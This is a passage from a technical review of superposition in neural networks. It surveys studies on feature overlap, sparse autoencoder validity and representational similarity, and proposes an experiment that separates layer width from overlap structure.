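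Image classifiers gave similar results. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect classes it did not target. The correlation was 0.89 when the last layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Strong weight decay brought the effect back in wide layers, much as it restored the clusters in the word autoencoder.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. Their experiments also don't involve transfer in the sense used here, because neither network learns from the other.

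### Strange overlaps that recur in different models

If overlaps between unrelated features were just accidents of packing, they should differ from model to model. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features with dissimilar meanings but similar directions in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. Strengthening one feature of a pair shifted the model's predictions towards the other, with larger shifts for larger overlaps.

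Many of these odd pairs appeared in both models, and they partly predicted the behaviour of much larger ones. When the prompt contained text associated with overlapping features, location words entered the 30 most likely next words of Llama-3.1 70B in 28.2% of cases, compared with 24.5% for random text. For science words, the figures were 48.2% and 42.2%. The effect was weak or absent for several other kinds of feature, and in Gemma-2 9B it was negligible for science words (20.4% against 20.2%).

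Gong and colleagues then asked two language models whether 459,229 of the recurring pairs had a less obvious connection. At least one model found a plausible connection for only 27.7% of them. One unexplained pair linked Beethoven with frustration, which the researchers speculate could reflect accounts of his deafness.

These overlaps may follow relations in text that people don't notice, or the short descriptions of the features may be too crude to show what the features have in common. Some overlaps recur between models, but the links between numbers and animals in subliminal learning depended heavily on a model's starting weights.

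### Reducing collisions by splitting neurons

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, reduced interference by adding neurons to a network without increasing its number of non-zero weights. In one task, the input was 32 true-or-false values in eight groups of four, and the right answer was "true" if all four values in any group were true. After training a network with eight neurons, they split each neuron in two, divided its input connections between the halves, and continued training.

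| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original eight neurons | 78.7% |
| Sixteen neurons, connections divided at random | 88.7% |
| Sixteen neurons, each group's connections kept together | 99.4% |

Two groups can collide in a neuron only if all eight of their inputs connect to it. After a random split, the probability that all eight end up in a particular half is 1/256. There are twice as many neurons as before, so the expected number of collisions falls to about 1/128 of its original value.

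The gains were largest when networks had few neurons relative to the number of groups. Networks with the same numbers of neurons and non-zero weights generally did worse when the split neurons shared inputs, so the extra neurons were not enough by themselves. Splitting also improved image classifiers, but there random splits did about as well as splits based on estimated groups of features, perhaps because the estimates were poor.

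The groups in the first task share no inputs, so what a network learns about one does not help with another. The result supports the view that overlap between unrelated features is harmful, but the task does not test overlap between related features, and it measures generalisation rather than transfer.

### Why the overlaps are hard to measure

Researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders to estimate the features of language models, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual tests don't show whether the estimates are right.

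The first experiment used 3,200 artificial features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of sparse autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. The fourth, which activates a fixed number of features on every input, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This is a problem for the structured-superposition hypothesis, because rare words such as "Beatles" relied most on overlap in the word autoencoder.

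The true features in Gemma-2 2B's activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The restricted versions scored about as well on how easily a language model could describe their features (0.87, against 0.90), on detecting concepts (0.69, against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73, against 0.72). In one comparison, even completely random directions matched the trained ones at detecting concepts. Overlaps between random directions contain no information about the model, so a good score on these tests does not validate the overlaps an autoencoder finds.

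Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not as a reason to abandon sparse autoencoders. Random directions also could not explain why insecure-code and toxic features were so much closer together in Gemma-2 2B than chance would predict. But that closeness may reflect the autoencoder's features more than the model's.

One can also compare two networks without estimating their features, using a similarity score such as *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). It measures whether the inputs that one network treats as similar are also similar in the other. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, prove that for uncorrelated features this score depends on the two overlap matrices. If two networks store the same *d* features along independent random directions in *m* dimensions, it is about

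m / (m + d + 1)

Two networks with 100 dimensions and the same 1,000 features score only 0.09. Two networks with 500 dimensions that share only half of their 1,000 features would score 0.17. Duplicate features can also distort the score, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reports that duplication alone can reduce it to zero. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), scores typically rose when the researchers compared sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons.

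However, this sensitivity to geometry is useful for studying transfer. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA measures how closely the best readouts of two networks agree, averaged over random tasks, if training penalises large readout weights. Two networks can therefore contain the same features but still score low because their readouts would generalise differently.

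Shi and colleagues conclude that no general result shows superposition improving generalisation. Their conclusion is about superposition as a whole, whereas the hypothesis is about which features overlap. No one seems to have tested the hypothesis directly.

### A design that separates width from overlap

Such an experiment would vary the width of a layer and the pattern of its overlaps independently. Suppose there are 200 artificial features in 20 groups of ten. The features are independent and equally common, and what relates the members of a group is that they need the same answer in most tasks. The layer has either 50 or 400 dimensions, and its overlaps take one of three forms:

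- **Following the data:** members of the same group overlap by 0.5, and members of different groups overlap as little as the width allows.
- **Scrambled:** the table of overlaps is the same, but the experimenter shuffles the names of the features so that unrelated features become neighbours.
- **None:** all the directions are orthogonal, which in the narrow layer is possible only if the network drops at least 150 features.

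Shuffling preserves the size of every overlap and changes only which features are neighbours. Because the features are independent and equally common, it also preserves the amount of recoverable information. If members of a group occurred together, as the words do in the word autoencoder, the unscrambled layer would reconstruct them better, and one could mistake that advantage for transfer. The information can be only approximately equal between the two widths, so the features should be rare enough for a good nonlinear decoder to recover almost all of them from either layer, and training should stop at the same loss in every condition.

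The test then uses two kinds of new task. In a related task, all members of a group need the same answer, and the network trains on half of the members. In an unrelated task, every feature's answer is random. No network could predict the answers for features it wasn't trained on, so this task measures only how much damage the overlaps do.

### Why width makes no difference to a readout

For a readout, algebra already gives part of the result. A linear readout that starts at zero and learns by gradient descent always has weights of the form

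v = (the sum of a_n·h_n over the training examples)

where each number a_n depends on the errors made so far. Its answer to a new input with activations h′ is the sum of a_n·⟨h_n, h′⟩. Each of these inner products depends only on the feature strengths and the overlap matrix, and so do the errors. The number of dimensions appears nowhere.

The same is true of a whole new network trained on top of a fixed layer. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) prove in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* that gradient descent can use the inputs only through their inner products if every input connects to every neuron in the new network's first layer and the starting weights favour no direction. Adam is an exception because it adapts the step size for each weight separately, so its results depend on how the directions are rotated relative to the neurons.

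Any set of overlaps that fits in a narrow layer also fits in a wide one, because one can copy the directions and leave the extra dimensions at zero. A readout would learn identically from either layer. A shortage of dimensions can therefore affect a readout's transfer only by changing the overlaps. If structured overlap in a wide layer produces transfer, the cause must be the similarity between related features.

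In the wide layer, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the right answers are +1 or −1 and the readout trains on five members of each group, one at a time, until it gets them all right. In the scrambled case, suppose each cluster of ten overlapping features comes from ten different groups and includes five trained features. The average squared errors on the untrained features are:

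| Overlaps in the wide layer | Related task | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|
| Following the data | 0.03 | 1.14 |
| Scrambled | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| None | 1 | 1 |

Overlap that follows the data almost solves the related task. The same amount of overlap in the wrong places is slightly worse than none.

This calculation takes the overlaps as given. The experiment is needed to test whether networks learn and keep such overlaps when all their layers train, and whether transfer then depends on them.

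### What each explanation predicts

The experiment should also test the shared-feature explanation by giving half of the groups an extra orthogonal feature that is active whenever any member of the group is. It should include combinations of features from different groups that never occurred together in training, because the factorised account is mainly about new combinations. The table shows how much transfer each explanation predicts, except for the narrow layer with no overlap, where every explanation predicts failure on tasks that need the dropped features.

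| Explanation | Narrow, following data | Narrow, scrambled | Wide, following data | Wide, scrambled | Wide, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured overlap, through similarity | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Structured overlap, only when room is short | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Shared features | Only in groups with a shared feature | Same, with more noise | Same | Same, with more noise | Same |
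| Factorised representation, on new combinations | Moderate | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Simplicity of the learned function | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Optimiser bias | Depends on optimiser | Depends on optimiser | Depends on optimiser | Depends on optimiser | Depends on optimiser |

The factorised account predicts strong transfer in two of the wide layers because different groups are orthogonal in both. The simplicity prediction assumes that the networks learned the same function on the original tasks and that only this function matters.

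If simplicity instead means small readout weights, it predicts the same order as structured overlap. Giving all ten members of a group the same answer requires squared weights that sum to 1.8 when the members overlap and 10 when they are orthogonal. With random answers, the sum averages 18.2 for overlapping members. Simplicity and structured overlap would then describe the same effect, as they may in emergent misalignment. Optimiser bias doesn't predict a fixed pattern, so each condition would need to be run with at least two optimisers.

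The design would not always distinguish overlap from shared features, because ten directions that each overlap with the others by 0.5 fit both descriptions, as in the chimpanzee and gorilla example.

### Which cells existing studies fill

Researchers have studied narrow layers the most. The word autoencoder has overlaps that follow the data, but its task was reconstruction, not transfer. In one study, random overlaps made new combinations of features harder for linear readouts to handle. In another, where every feature needed similar treatment, random overlaps sped up learning. None of these studies compared structured overlaps with a scrambled copy of the same overlaps.

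The taxi network is nearly an example of a wide layer with structured overlap, but nobody tested it for transfer. The networks that learned where plants grow showed transfer in a wide layer, though it may have come from shared coordinates.

Several studies are relevant to the wide layer without overlap. Networks generalise on modular addition with nearly orthogonal features, but the answers in that task depend on features that many inputs share. Wadia and colleagues removed similarity by *whitening* the inputs, a linear transformation that gives the data equal variance in every direction. If there are at least as many dimensions as examples, whitening makes all the examples orthogonal. When the transformation is computed from the test examples as well, the network's answers to them contain no information about the correct answers. With many more examples than dimensions, whitening should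 do little harm to generalisation.

Whitening removes the similarity due to both shared features and overlap, so the experiment shows that generalisation needs some kind of similarity, but not which kind. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) describes a milder intervention, which fixes two layers so that their directions are all equally far apart. According to earlier work it cites, such a constraint does not reduce performance on familiar data. The paper's stated aim in adding these layers is to impede transfer.

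No experiment appears to have tested a wide layer with scrambled overlaps. Such a test would need a network with known features and a training penalty that pulls the overlap matrix towards a scrambled target while the other layers learn. Comparing this network with an otherwise identical one whose target follows the data would test the hypothesis's fourth claim without changing the width or dropping any features.
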